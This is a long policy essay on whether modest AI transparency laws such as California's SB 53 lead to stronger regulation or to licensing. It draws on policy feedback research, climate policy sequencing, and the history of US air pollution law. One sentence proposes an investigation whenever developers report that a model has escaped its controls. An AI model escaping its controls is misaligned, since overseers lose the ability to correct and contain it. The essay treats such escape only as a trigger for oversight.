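In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended "muddling through". He argued that officials can't foresee all the effects of a large reform, so they do better to change existing policy slightly, watch the results and adjust. Their mistakes then stay small enough to correct. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure when nobody knows how dangerous AI models will become, provided the first step leaves later choices open.

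Some early rules don't build support for later ones. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviews research on how laws change politics, including laws that became almost impossible to undo. American workers' Social Security contributions pay the pensions of people who have already retired. Under a switch to private pensions, one generation would have to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own, which made privatization unfeasible for Ronald Reagan. Margaret Thatcher could move Britain towards private pensions because its state earnings-related scheme had not yet matured. A duty to publish a safety framework is much easier to reverse because nobody has made life plans that depend on it.

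People also draw different lessons from the same law. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organized to demand still more. Middle-class reformers saw the same pensions as a patronage scandal, and their distrust helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal.

A law can also weaken its own support if it imposes unexpected losses on groups organized enough to fight back, or if politicians campaign on those losses. Pierson's example is the regulation Congress passed in the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once. Executives became more aware of their common interests and built up organizations such as the Business Roundtable to defend them. The campaign to preempt state AI laws looks like a similar reaction, although it began before California passed SB 53. Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argue in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*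 that negative feedback is likely to be very common. Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold.

### Four routes from a modest law

A transparency law could lead to stronger rules by producing evidence, training officials, creating groups that want more regulation, or making the next rule cheaper to obey.

Incident reports can show legislators which precautions fail. Published frameworks let them compare companies, so they can require all developers to run a test that most already run. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that shaped SB 53, that California amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. This is encouraging but limited evidence that legislators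 learn from disclosure, because the amendments widened a duty to notify people and did not set a security standard.

Officials who administer a modest law may acquire the skills a stronger one needs, but only if the work is similar. When the Depression came, Sweden's officials could build on existing public works programs to create jobs. Britain's officials had experience with unemployment insurance, so they were better prepared to pay more benefits than to create jobs. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services will learn to receive and summarize reports, but not to test models, which the law doesn't require. Pierson expects new laws to build specialized skills mainly when officials have to intervene closely in complex activities, and transparency laws largely avoid such intervention.

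A law can also create a group whose income or membership depends on it. Sweden let unions run unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Union membership rose quickly in countries that used this design, and stayed higher there than elsewhere. Illinois's audit requirement could build up a profession of AI auditors with a similar interest in keeping the requirement and extending it to more companies. They would want more audits but not necessarily stricter ones, since developers choose and pay them. SB 53 requires no audits, so it creates a weaker group of supporters. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project can use the frameworks companies must publish under the law, but it gives them no income.

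Finally, complying with one rule may make it cheaper to comply with the next. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Once a developer has documented its tests, letting an outsider check the documents costs relatively little. But having the documents does little to reduce the cost of a rule that can stop a release, because much of that cost comes from the delay.

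Only the first of these routes depends directly on how dangerous the models turn out to be. Even if AI proves harmless, auditors will want more work, and compliant companies will find further rules cheaper to follow. These pressures can therefore produce a ratchet as easily as a stepping stone, which is why they worry people who fear that modest rules will lead to excessive ones. Trained officials may also want a larger role for their agency, but they are better able to recognize a false alarm.

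### What climate policy did first

Climate researchers have studied how governments can use these effects deliberately by choosing early measures that remove obstacles to later ones, an approach they call sequencing. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues illustrate it with Germany and California in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). Their earlier working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), identifies four barriers and describes how early measures reduced each one.

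| Barrier | Early measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean technology was expensive | From 2000, Germany guaranteed renewable electricity producers a fixed price | Costs fell sharply, and Germany raised its targets |
| Established industries opposed climate policy and few companies supported it | Both places helped a renewable energy industry to grow | In California, that industry and the utilities helped defend the state's climate law against a 2010 ballot initiative |
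| Officials lacked expertise | Germany's environment ministry took charge of a small renewables law in 1991; California's Air Resources Board had regulated air quality for decades | The ministry designed the more ambitious law of 2000; the board took on climate policy |
| Other places could benefit without acting | California set stricter car emission standards, which other states could adopt | Federal standards rose repeatedly |

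California and Germany both raised their renewable energy targets over time. At the start of the 2000s, each aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewables by 2020. California later raised its 2020 target to 33%, and Germany to 30%. California then set a target of 50% by 2030, and Germany set one of at least 80% by 2050.

The growth of Germany's program threatened its survival. The government had not capped the amount of new capacity it would support, and a surge of costly solar installations followed. The surcharge that paid for the program rose 47%, from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. After strong public criticism, the government reformed the subsidies and moved towards setting them by auction. By 2016 it had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from at least part of the surcharge. These concessions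 probably helped the program survive.

Pahle and colleagues hoped sequencing would eventually make large-scale carbon pricing possible, but carbon pricing had spread slowly. In 2016 it covered only about 13% of global emissions, usually at low prices. Countries can also abandon it, as Australia did in 2014, two years after introducing a carbon price.

The two case studies can't show how often sequencing works, because Pahle and colleagues chose places that were already leaders in climate policy. They also acknowledge that proving an early measure caused a later one is very difficult. Global markets drove much of the fall in solar costs, for example, so Germany's targets might have risen even without its subsidies. In *Starting low, reaching high*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle found further support for sequencing in the EU's emissions trading system and renewables directive. They conclude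 that cost controls and compensation for reluctant participants may help rules become stricter, which fits Germany's experience.

Germany's early solar subsidies helped reduce the cost of replacing coal by making solar panels cheaper, but publishing an AI safety framework doesn't by itself make it cheaper to make a model safe. It could do so indirectly if companies copied each other's best methods or invested more in research on testing.

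The other difference is that climate policymakers already knew they wanted emissions to fall. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, advises governments to start with measures that build interest groups in favor of later policy. This is sensible advice for governments that know where they want policy to go. With AI, one reason to start small is to find out whether stronger rules are needed, and it would be odd to start by creating groups that would profit from them.

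### Evidence as the reason to start small

The California Report argues that early rules can produce the evidence that later ones need. Bommasani and colleagues begin with a dilemma from an international scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. If governments act on thin evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The California Report recommends rules that produce evidence in the meantime, though it doesn't endorse any particular bill. It calls for companies to disclose more, outside researchers to have legal protection when they test models, and the government to set up a system for collecting reports of harm.

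The report cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about how their models affect society. Disclosure alone can't fill these gaps, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. This is the report's main argument for outside testing. Thousands of independent researchers can look for problems that a company's own staff would miss, and they have less reason to play down what they find.

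For incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and revising the list regularly. SB 53 has such a list. But they also warn that early choices can last for decades. The internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and the resulting security weaknesses persisted after the public came online. If nobody revises SB 53's definitions, its requirement that most reportable incidents involve actual harm could also persist.

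The following month, Anthropic proposed its own transparency rules in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), arguing that disclosure could help give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. Disclosure would be an interim step while industry, government and researchers develop safety standards, which Anthropic expects to take months or years. Anthropic opposes rigid government standards partly because methods for testing models go out of date within months.

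The leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so a law based on Anthropic's proposal would initially have produced less new evidence than one might expect. Its main benefit would have been to stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures later, when models are more powerful and the information matters more. The proposal also doesn't specify what evidence would justify further regulation. Anthropic could keep objecting to rigid standards however alarming the evidence became, since testing methods may keep changing quickly. A company can therefore sincerely support disclosure as a way of learning and still find reasons to reject every later rule.

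### Taking the bill on offer

People who want stronger rules have to decide whether to accept a modest bill or hold out for a better one. By June 2025 New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not yet signed it. The bill would require developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

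Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who believes that catastrophic AI risks call for targeted regulation, opposed it. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, attributes four objections to him:

- The penalties, of $10 million to $30 million, might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- The state Attorney General had limited resources and would use them badly.
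- Terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous.
- There might not be enough independent auditors to check whether companies complied.

Peter Salib, a law professor, replied that objections like these apply to almost any law, since every regulator has limited resources and every law contains some vague terms. He thought the bill handled these problems fairly well, because few startups spend $100 million on training and companies could choose their own precautions. Frazier preferred a uniform federal law and supported a ban on state AI laws, but Salib saw no chance that the Trump administration would accept federal safety rules. He added that one state law could not create a patchwork, and that Congress could still override state laws if a patchwork developed.

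Frazier's point about auditors is a better reason to phase in audits than to reject them. Few people will train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them, and a law with a start date several years away would give the profession time to grow. The earlier version of SB 53 took this approach.

Events have mostly supported Salib's forecasts. Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December 2026, and the transparency provisions of the three state laws are nearly identical. But when New York aligned the RAISE Act with SB 53, which has no general duty to take reasonable precautions, the act became weaker than the bill Salib had defended.

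Salib compares the bill with a worse law or no law at all, and doesn't consider that passing it might make a stronger law less likely. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose a strong law has a 30% chance of passing if its supporters hold out for it, and a modest law would provide a fifth of its protection. If *p* is the chance of getting the strong law after passing the modest one, the choice is between these amounts of expected protection:

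- Accept the modest bill: *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)
- Hold out for the strong one: 0.3

Accepting is better if *p* is above 12.5%. The modest law could cut the chance of a strong law by more than half and still be worth passing. But if it provided only a twentieth of the strong law's protection, *p* would have to be above about 26%, so even a small drop in the chance of a strong law could make passing it a mistake. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for a bill that requires reasonable precautions than for one that only requires disclosure. The calculation also leaves out a reason to accept, which is that the modest law protects people while they wait for a stronger one. Salib gives this a lot of weight because AI could change enormously in four years.

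### From a report to a decision

Evidence leads to stronger rules only if someone has the power to act on it and a reason to do so. Pierson describes a study of five American states that considered unemployment insurance before the federal government did. Wisconsin adopted it early, partly because it had a network of people experienced in promoting such policies. But across the five states, expert support achieved little without strong backing in the legislature.

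The California Report's account of the early internet shows that evidence of a problem may not lead to rules that address it. Researchers had written about weak computer security since at least the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of control and infected 5% to 10% of all the computers on the internet within a day. The government prosecuted him, but the weaknesses that had allowed the program to spread remained, and policymakers still dealt mainly with individual incidents. Even when evidence does lead to binding rules, it can take many years, as it did with US air pollution law between 1955 and 1970.

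Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone can use them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports. They also note that people often fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. An AI office with a small staff could easily end up with incomplete reports and no time to investigate them.

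People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same reports. If California receives very few incident reports in a year, one legislator may conclude that the models are safe and another that companies are missing or hiding problems. Pierson cites research showing that people tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Legislators could limit this by deciding in advance what would justify action. For example, they could require an independent investigation whenever two developers report that a model has escaped its controls. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend a concrete plan for analyzing disclosures and basing decisions on them.

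SB 53's annual reports to the legislature are only part of such a plan, because nobody has to respond to them. The 2016 chemicals act goes much further and requires EPA to act on any unreasonable risk it finds. To create a similar duty for AI, legislators would have to agree on what counts as an unreasonable risk, a question they avoided by choosing a transparency law. They could more easily agree to require a public hearing and a written response to each annual report.

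California responded to the AI attacks of 2026 through a panel that Newsom convened, not through any procedure in SB 53. Those attacks were public and had identifiable victims. A dangerous failure inside a company, known only from a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services, would put much less pressure on a governor to act.

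## US air pollution law, 1955 to 1970

In 1955 Congress paid for research into air pollution but gave federal officials no power to stop it. Congress then passed three more air pollution laws, each stronger than the last. By the end of 1970 it had also ordered car makers to cut the main pollutants from cars by 90% and told the new EPA to set air quality standards for the whole country.

Scholars disagree about how much the early laws contributed. Ahlers (2015), in *Origins of the Clean Air Act*, argues that they supplied the legal framework for the 1970 act. Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, write that before 1970 the United States had no pollution-control law that would count as meaningful today. Both could be right, because the early laws could have been weak and still provided that framework.

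### Research and conferences

Smog killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and more than 3,000 in London in 1952, and it was a recurring problem in Los Angeles. Senator Thomas Kuchel of California sponsored the 1955 air pollution act, which was two pages long. It let the Surgeon General fund research, share the results and investigate a local problem if a state or local agency asked. Congress authorized $5 million a year for five years and imposed no duties on polluters or states. The Senate committee behind the act thought that controlling pollution was mainly the states' job and that scientists didn't yet understand the causes well enough. It expected the five-year limit to prompt a review.

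Congress extended the funding in 1959, and in 1960 it ordered a study of how car exhaust affects health. In February 1963 President Kennedy asked for a stronger law. He cited research linking air pollution to heart and lung disease, and estimates that it caused up to $11 billion in economic damage a year. The Clean Air Act of December 1963 largely followed his proposals. The federal government would pay up to two-thirds of the cost of a state or local control program, and up to three-quarters for a regional one. Whenever the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) found that a pollutant was harmful, it had to publish "criteria", a summary of the evidence on the pollutant's effects at different concentrations. States could decide whether to turn the criteria into limits.

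HEW could now also act against polluters, but only slowly. It had to call a conference of the government agencies involved and allow at least six months for a remedy. If that failed, it held a public hearing and gave the polluter at least six more months before it could ask the Attorney General to sue. If the pollution stayed within one state, HEW generally needed a request from that state's authorities. Chemical manufacturers wanted HEW to stay out of disputes between states too, unless the states asked for help.

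HEW held ten of these conferences, and only one led to a reported court decision. It concerned a plant in Bishopville, Maryland, that processed chicken waste and sent foul smells over the border into Selbyville, Delaware. The two states had been trying to stop the smell since about 1959. Delaware asked HEW for help in 1965, and the steps took years:

- November 1965: HEW held the conference, which the company did not have to attend.
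- May 1967: a board held the public hearing, and HEW gave the company until December to install controls.
- March 1968: the Attorney General sued.
- November 1968: the company settled, agreeing to close if the smell continued. It did continue, and a court ordered the plant to shut.
- May 1970: the Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal.

A procedure that needs four and a half years to win a case against one plant can't control thousands of factories, and the plant kept operating until 1981. Ahlers defends the procedure by pointing out that the government won every reported decision and that some of the delay came from the court's demand for more evidence, which is a reasonable defense of the law's design.

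### Why industry might want a federal law

In December 1964 HEW told Congress that conflicting state rules for mass-produced cars could have a "chaotic effect". California already required exhaust controls on 1966 models. Car makers testified that they could fit similar equipment to all new American cars by the 1968 model year if federal law required it.

In October 1965, Congress required the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to set standards for new cars if it judged that their emissions contributed to dangerous pollution. HEW also had to consider feasibility and cost. A manufacturer could submit a prototype for testing and receive a certificate that covered cars of substantially the same design. Selling a car that broke the rules could bring a fine of up to $1,000, or about $7,500 in 2014 money. HEW issued its first limits within six months.

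*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, argues that this early federal action came about because two well-organized industries feared worse rules from states and cities. Car makers might have had to design different cars for different states, under rules that grew stricter as states copied one another. Soft coal producers faced local limits on the sulfur in fuel, which could shut them out of whole markets. Lobbying by environmentalists could hardly explain the federal action, because they had little organized power in Washington in 1965.

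The 1967 act fits this account fairly well. It barred states other than California from setting their own emission standards for new cars. President Johnson had asked for national emission limits on particular industries, but Congress ordered a two-year study of them instead. The act let states set air quality standards for their regions first, and HEW could set them if the states didn't. Congress also told HEW to reconsider the criteria it had already published, including a report on sulfur oxides that the coal industry disliked.

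But industry pressure is only part of the explanation. HEW had its own reasons for wanting national car standards, and the chemical manufacturers had preferred to leave control with the states. The Senate subcommittee that rejected Johnson's limits said uniform rules would neglect the most polluted places. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) offers a different explanation, based on competition between states. Older industrial states were already moving towards regulation, and a national minimum would impose costs on their less developed competitors too.

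Whatever the industries' motives, once HEW set the standards for new cars in 49 states, people who wanted cleaner cars had to persuade only Congress. In 1970 Congress kept the system that car makers had accepted and made the limits far stricter. The coal industry also lost its protection that year, when national standards replaced the states' own. AI companies that want one federal law to replace state laws are taking a similar risk, though a weak law could benefit them for years before a later Congress strengthened it.

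### California's exemption

California escaped the 1967 ban because it had started regulating early. Its climate and mountains made its smog unusually bad, and it had created a state board to control vehicle pollution in 1960. Congress told HEW to waive the ban for any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966, the date of the first federal standards, and only California qualified.

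HEW could refuse a waiver if California didn't need stricter standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the state's rules were inconsistent with the federal system, which took account of feasibility and cost. Car makers therefore faced at most two sets of standards, while California could keep testing stricter rules. Congress later let other states adopt California's standards.

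A federal AI law could include a similar exemption for states that already regulate frontier developers. This would preserve some experimentation without allowing fifty different sets of rules. But if the exemption depended on federal permission, states would lose it if that permission were withdrawn.

### The 1970 act

The state procedure was slow because states had to set new standards and write a new plan each time HEW published criteria for another class of pollutants. The Supreme Court wrote in *Train v. NRDC* (1975) that the states had made little progress by 1970 and that Congress responded by "taking a stick to the States".

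By then pollution had become a major political issue. The environment ranked behind only the Vietnam War and the economy in White House polling, and millions of people joined the first Earth Day demonstrations in April 1970. President Nixon had promised action in January, and the idea of national air quality standards came from his administration. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution, hoped to run for president. In May a study group led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused Muskie of being soft on industry, which made it harder for him to accept a modest bill.

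Elliott and his co-authors call the result a "politicians' dilemma". In the passage that Daniels and colleagues quote, they suggest that Nixon and Muskie kept outbidding each other until the law was stricter than either would have preferred. It had four main parts:

- EPA sets national air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets them.
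- Each state chooses how to meet the standards and submits a plan for EPA's approval. The 1970 act generally gave states three years from approval to meet the health standards.
- EPA sets national emission limits for new factories and power plants, industry by industry, and for especially hazardous pollutants.
- Car makers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by 1976.

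Congress set the car targets without knowing whether anyone could meet them. Car makers objected and won extensions, but they also introduced the catalytic converter in 1975. New cars first met the standards in 1981, after Congress had amended them.

The hazardous pollutants program achieved much less. Congress left EPA to decide which pollutants were hazardous, and in twenty years EPA set standards for seven. In 1990 Congress named 189 pollutants itself. Contrary to a simple ratchet theory, agencies with broad powers don't necessarily keep expanding their rules.

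### Benefits and costs

In a 1997 report to Congress, EPA estimated that clean air programs had produced benefits worth $22.2 trillion between 1970 and 1990, with a range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion. It put the direct cost of compliance at about $0.5 trillion, about a tenth of the lowest benefit estimate.

Most of the benefit came from preventing early deaths, which EPA valued at $4.8 million each. Critics disputed how many deaths fine particles cause, and whether EPA should use the same value for someone who would otherwise have lived only a few more months. EPA also compared actual pollution with a world in which federal, state and local controls stayed at 1970 levels. Some states would surely have tightened their rules without the federal law, so the law was responsible for only part of the estimated benefits and costs. These problems make the exact ratio doubtful, but they would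 have to be very large to eliminate a tenfold margin.

The estimates suggest that strong rules were justified, even if politicians adopted them partly to outdo each other. But the estimates cover the rules as a whole, so they don't show that each standard was set at the right level.

### Would the 1970 act have passed without the earlier laws?

Much of its design came from them:

| Part of the 1970 act | Earlier version | What changed in 1970 |
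|---|---|---|
| National air quality standards | HEW published criteria (1963), and states got the first chance to set standards based on them (1967) | EPA sets the standards |
| State plans | States that set standards also wrote plans to meet them (1967) | Every state must have a plan, with deadlines |
| Limits on hazardous pollutants | Congress ordered a study of national emission limits (1967) | EPA sets national limits |
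| Car standards | HEW set limits after considering feasibility and cost (1965) | Congress itself required 90% cuts |

The early laws also let EPA start quickly. It issued its first national air quality standards on April 30, 1971, four months after the act, because HEW had already written most of the scientific criteria. EPA also took over HEW's air pollution staff. Annual funding authorized for this work had grown from $5 million in the 1950s to $134 million for 1970, almost a nineteenfold increase after inflation. Congress could have demanded national standards in 1970 without that preparation, but EPA would probably have needed years to write them.

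Public opinion seems to explain the strictness of the 1970 act better than the earlier laws do. In 1967 Congress refused Johnson's request for national emission limits. Three years later it went much further, although scientists' understanding of the problem had changed much less than the public's concern. The states' slow progress had also become clearer, so public concern can't be the whole explanation. But concern about the environment could produce a major law without a comparable fifteen-year series of smaller ones. It did so with the National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on January 1, 1970, and required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects.

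Congress would therefore probably have passed some strong air pollution law in the early 1970s even if it had done nothing in 1955. The 1955 act was probably the least important of the four early laws, since California began regulating cars for its own reasons. The laws of 1963 to 1967 mattered more because they gave Congress a tested framework and showed that conferences and voluntary state standards were too slow.

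The 1967 act may also have delayed stronger rules, since Congress chose it over Johnson's proposal. If so, it was a substitute for about three years. Its failure was easy to notice because HEW had to report to Congress every January on the states' progress and people could see the smog. Congress also had HEW-funded research that polluters didn't control, whereas the evidence under SB 53 comes mainly from the AI companies.

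### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In 1955 Congress wrote of "dangers to the public health and welfare" from air pollution. By 1965 a similar phrase had become the test for regulating cars. In 2009 EPA used the current version to find that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and that finding became the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The historian Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors argue that scientists had already told Congress these gases were dangerous before it passed the 1970 act.

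The Trump administration and Congress have undone much of this. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling waivers for several California vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Congress used a fast procedure for overturning federal regulations, although GAO had concluded that the procedure did not cover the waivers. California and other states sued.

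In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate cars to address global climate change, according to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). EPA also claimed that eliminating all US vehicle emissions would have no material effect on the global climate through 2100. The repeal freed car makers from rules meant to cut their fleets' emissions by nearly 50% between 2026 and 2032, as Roll Call's *EPA’s end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026) reports. The head of their main trade association had called the targets a "stretch" in 2024 and now called them "unachievable".

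The repeal took effect on April 20 but left the standards for traditional and hazardous air pollutants in place (Jones 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). The repeal may not last, because 24 states and a coalition of health and environmental groups have challenged it in court (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*).

These reversals are evidence against the idea that regulation can only grow. The greenhouse gas rules had survived for more than a decade, but one administration repealed them within a year of announcing that it would. They were easier to remove than the core of the 1970 act because they rested on EPA's reading of the law, which a later EPA could change. Congress would have to pass a new statute to abolish the duty to set health-based air quality standards.

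Even when officials can repeal a rule, they may not base that decision on evidence. EPA's main reason for the repeal was legal and did not depend on showing that greenhouse gases are harmless. States may also be unable to limit these emissions themselves, because the 1967 ban on state standards for new cars is still law. If courts uphold both the repeal and the ban, neither the federal government nor any state will be able to limit greenhouse gases from new cars unless California wins back its waivers or Congress changes the law.

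## How reporting duties could lead to licensing and protect incumbents

Some people who doubt that AI is very dangerous expect transparency laws to expand, as US air pollution law did between 1955 and 1970, until companies need permission to release models. They also expect the largest companies to welcome this, because the rules would keep smaller competitors out.

Critics usually claim that reporting duties could both lead to licensing and protect incumbents, but either could happen alone. The duties could lead to licensing that large companies hate, or they could favor large companies without ever leading to licensing.

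### The critics' case

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made both claims in 2023, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They expected a long fight over any new federal AI agency, so they thought policymakers would probably start with transparency rules such as impact assessments and audits. They called this "The Transparency Trap". Developers update AI systems weekly or daily, and auditors must make subjective judgments about competing values such as privacy and accuracy. If companies needed someone else to formally approve these documents, instead of only having to write them, many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them, and opponents of AI could use each one as a veto.

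Thierer and Chilson also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. They thought the risk was highest for an agency that regulates a single industry, because both the agency and the established companies want to avoid disruption. Companies that help design the first rules can raise their rivals' costs.

A few weeks after California enacted SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

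Other critics worry more about the accumulation of laws than about any single one. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* accepts that most of California's new AI laws are manageable, but argues that new rules "often suffocate ideas a little at a time". It also asks how an industry can thrive under a constant threat of more legislation. That threat could discourage investment even if licensing never came.

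The argument doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Legislators pass a reporting law because it is cheap and hard to oppose. If the reports are alarming, supporters can use them to justify stricter rules. If they aren't, supporters can say that companies are hiding something and ask for audits. Large companies accept the rules because they can afford to comply. If the danger turns out to be small, few people will campaign for repeal, because nobody will know which models the rules kept from being released.

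### When a first step makes the next one likelier

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined such arguments in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision you oppose. You may see a clear line between the two decisions, but other people will decide where to draw it.

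He also explains when there is no slope. Suppose 30% of voters want no police cameras on street lamps, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want both. The middle group can vote with the enthusiasts to install the cameras, then with the opponents to keep out face recognition. Some supporters of AI transparency are like this middle group, such as Dean Ball, who wants disclosure but would vote against going much further. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes a basic standard of transparency as the government's first task and rejects a heavier regime as too damaging to innovation and open science.

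A slope exists only if something changes between the two votes, such as the cost. In another of Volokh's examples, 60% of people like cameras with face recognition in principle and another 20% like only plain cameras, but 30% of each group think the equipment is too expensive. Face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, while plain cameras would get 56%, which he assumes is enough to pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to the expense disappears, and face recognition passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

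Three other routes work through people's opinions and attention. In the attitude-altering route, voters who have no time to study a subject take an existing law as evidence that the reasons for it are sound. In the small-change route, people ignore a series of steps that are each too minor to fight over. In the political momentum route, legislators can't measure a movement's strength directly, so they judge it by the last victory and become reluctant to oppose the movement.

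Volokh thinks some of these routes are much more plausible than others in any given case. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier to carry out, because the police know whose homes to search and may more easily get a warrant.

### From registration to approval

A state that begins by requiring frontier developers to register could reach licensing in four steps. It could require incident reports, then audits, then a minimum safety standard, and finally approval before release.

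Registration probably contributes little to the adoption of incident reporting, since California required incident reports without creating a register first. Still, the step from one to the other is easy. A register lists the companies an agency would need to ask, which makes asking easier, and legislators would only have to believe that companies have incidents worth reporting.

Incident reports could lead to audits because officials learn from handling the reports. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments that may face transformative AI, recommends reporting duties partly so that governments develop expertise in collecting and analyzing information about frontier AI. But that experience wouldn't extend to testing models, as is also the case with California's Office of Emergency Services.

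Disappointment with companies' reports is a more likely reason for legislators to support audits. Volokh describes voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but, once it is banned, prefer strict enforcement to seeing the ban ignored. Similarly, a legislator who disliked SB 53 might support audits if companies filed uninformative reports. This would require reports that look unreliable, enough legislators who mind, and people able to do the audits. Illinois adopted audits before California had published its first annual summary of incidents, so disappointment with that summary can't explain Illinois's decision.

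An audit requirement doesn't need a common safety standard, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework. A standard would become easier to impose if auditors developed similar tests and most companies already passed them. It would also require experts to agree on which test results are unacceptable, and they don't yet.

Voters' attitudes matter too, but their effect depends on what voters think audits are for. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph lawbreakers, and others that it may record everyone in public. Voters could likewise conclude from an AI audit law that companies should keep their promises, or that the state is responsible for making models safe, but only the second idea supports a minimum standard.

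Volokh expects laws to influence attitudes most when a subject is complex and few people already feel strongly about it. He expects less influence when the public sees a law as a deal for special interests. This route to licensing would therefore be less likely if people believed Sacks's accusation. The nudge experiments also count against this route, because a weak measure reduced support for a stronger one.

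A minimum standard lets a company release a model and answer for it afterwards, whereas approval regulation makes the company wait for permission. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government license that depends on them. To adopt it, legislators would need to believe that penalties come too late to prevent the worst harms, and an agency would need to test models fast enough to keep the delay tolerable. A state with audits and a binding standard would already have most of the testing system but not the power to block a release, and adding that power would cost less than building everything at once. The argument that earlier rules lower the cost of later ones is therefore most convincing at this last step.

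The small-change route is least convincing for the move to licensing, because companies would notice if they suddenly had to wait for permission. It works better for adjustments within a stage, such as a lower revenue threshold or a longer list of reportable incidents. Volokh points out that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh change in a series, but AI companies and their trade associations seem to stay interested, judging by how many provisions of SB 53 they got legislators to cut.

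Momentum from earlier wins could help at every stage. When the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress had broken. SB 53 may have given AI safety groups a similar reputation for being able to beat their opponents, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But defeats also affect momentum, and other legislators could see how easily a White House letter stopped Utah's transparency bill.

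The process could also stop at any step. If each of the four steps had a 60% chance of following the one before, a state that registered developers would reach licensing about 13% of the time. At 80% per step, it would get there 41% of the time. These figures are invented, and they don't measure the effect of registration because some states would adopt licensing without it and legislators can skip steps.

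### Licensing as a stated aim

Some researchers have openly called for licensing, or at least for governments to consider it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to develop one. They point out, in a passage the AI Now Institute quotes, that licensing is common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The paper also recommends registration and reporting requirements.

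Politicians took up the idea in 2023. At a Senate hearing that May, witnesses including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at least partly supported proposals that included licensing for powerful AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later put licensing and a new AI agency into a regulatory framework, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Academic work has since become more cautious. Carpenter and Ezell, who studied whether drug-style approval could work for frontier AI, doubted that a simple version would.

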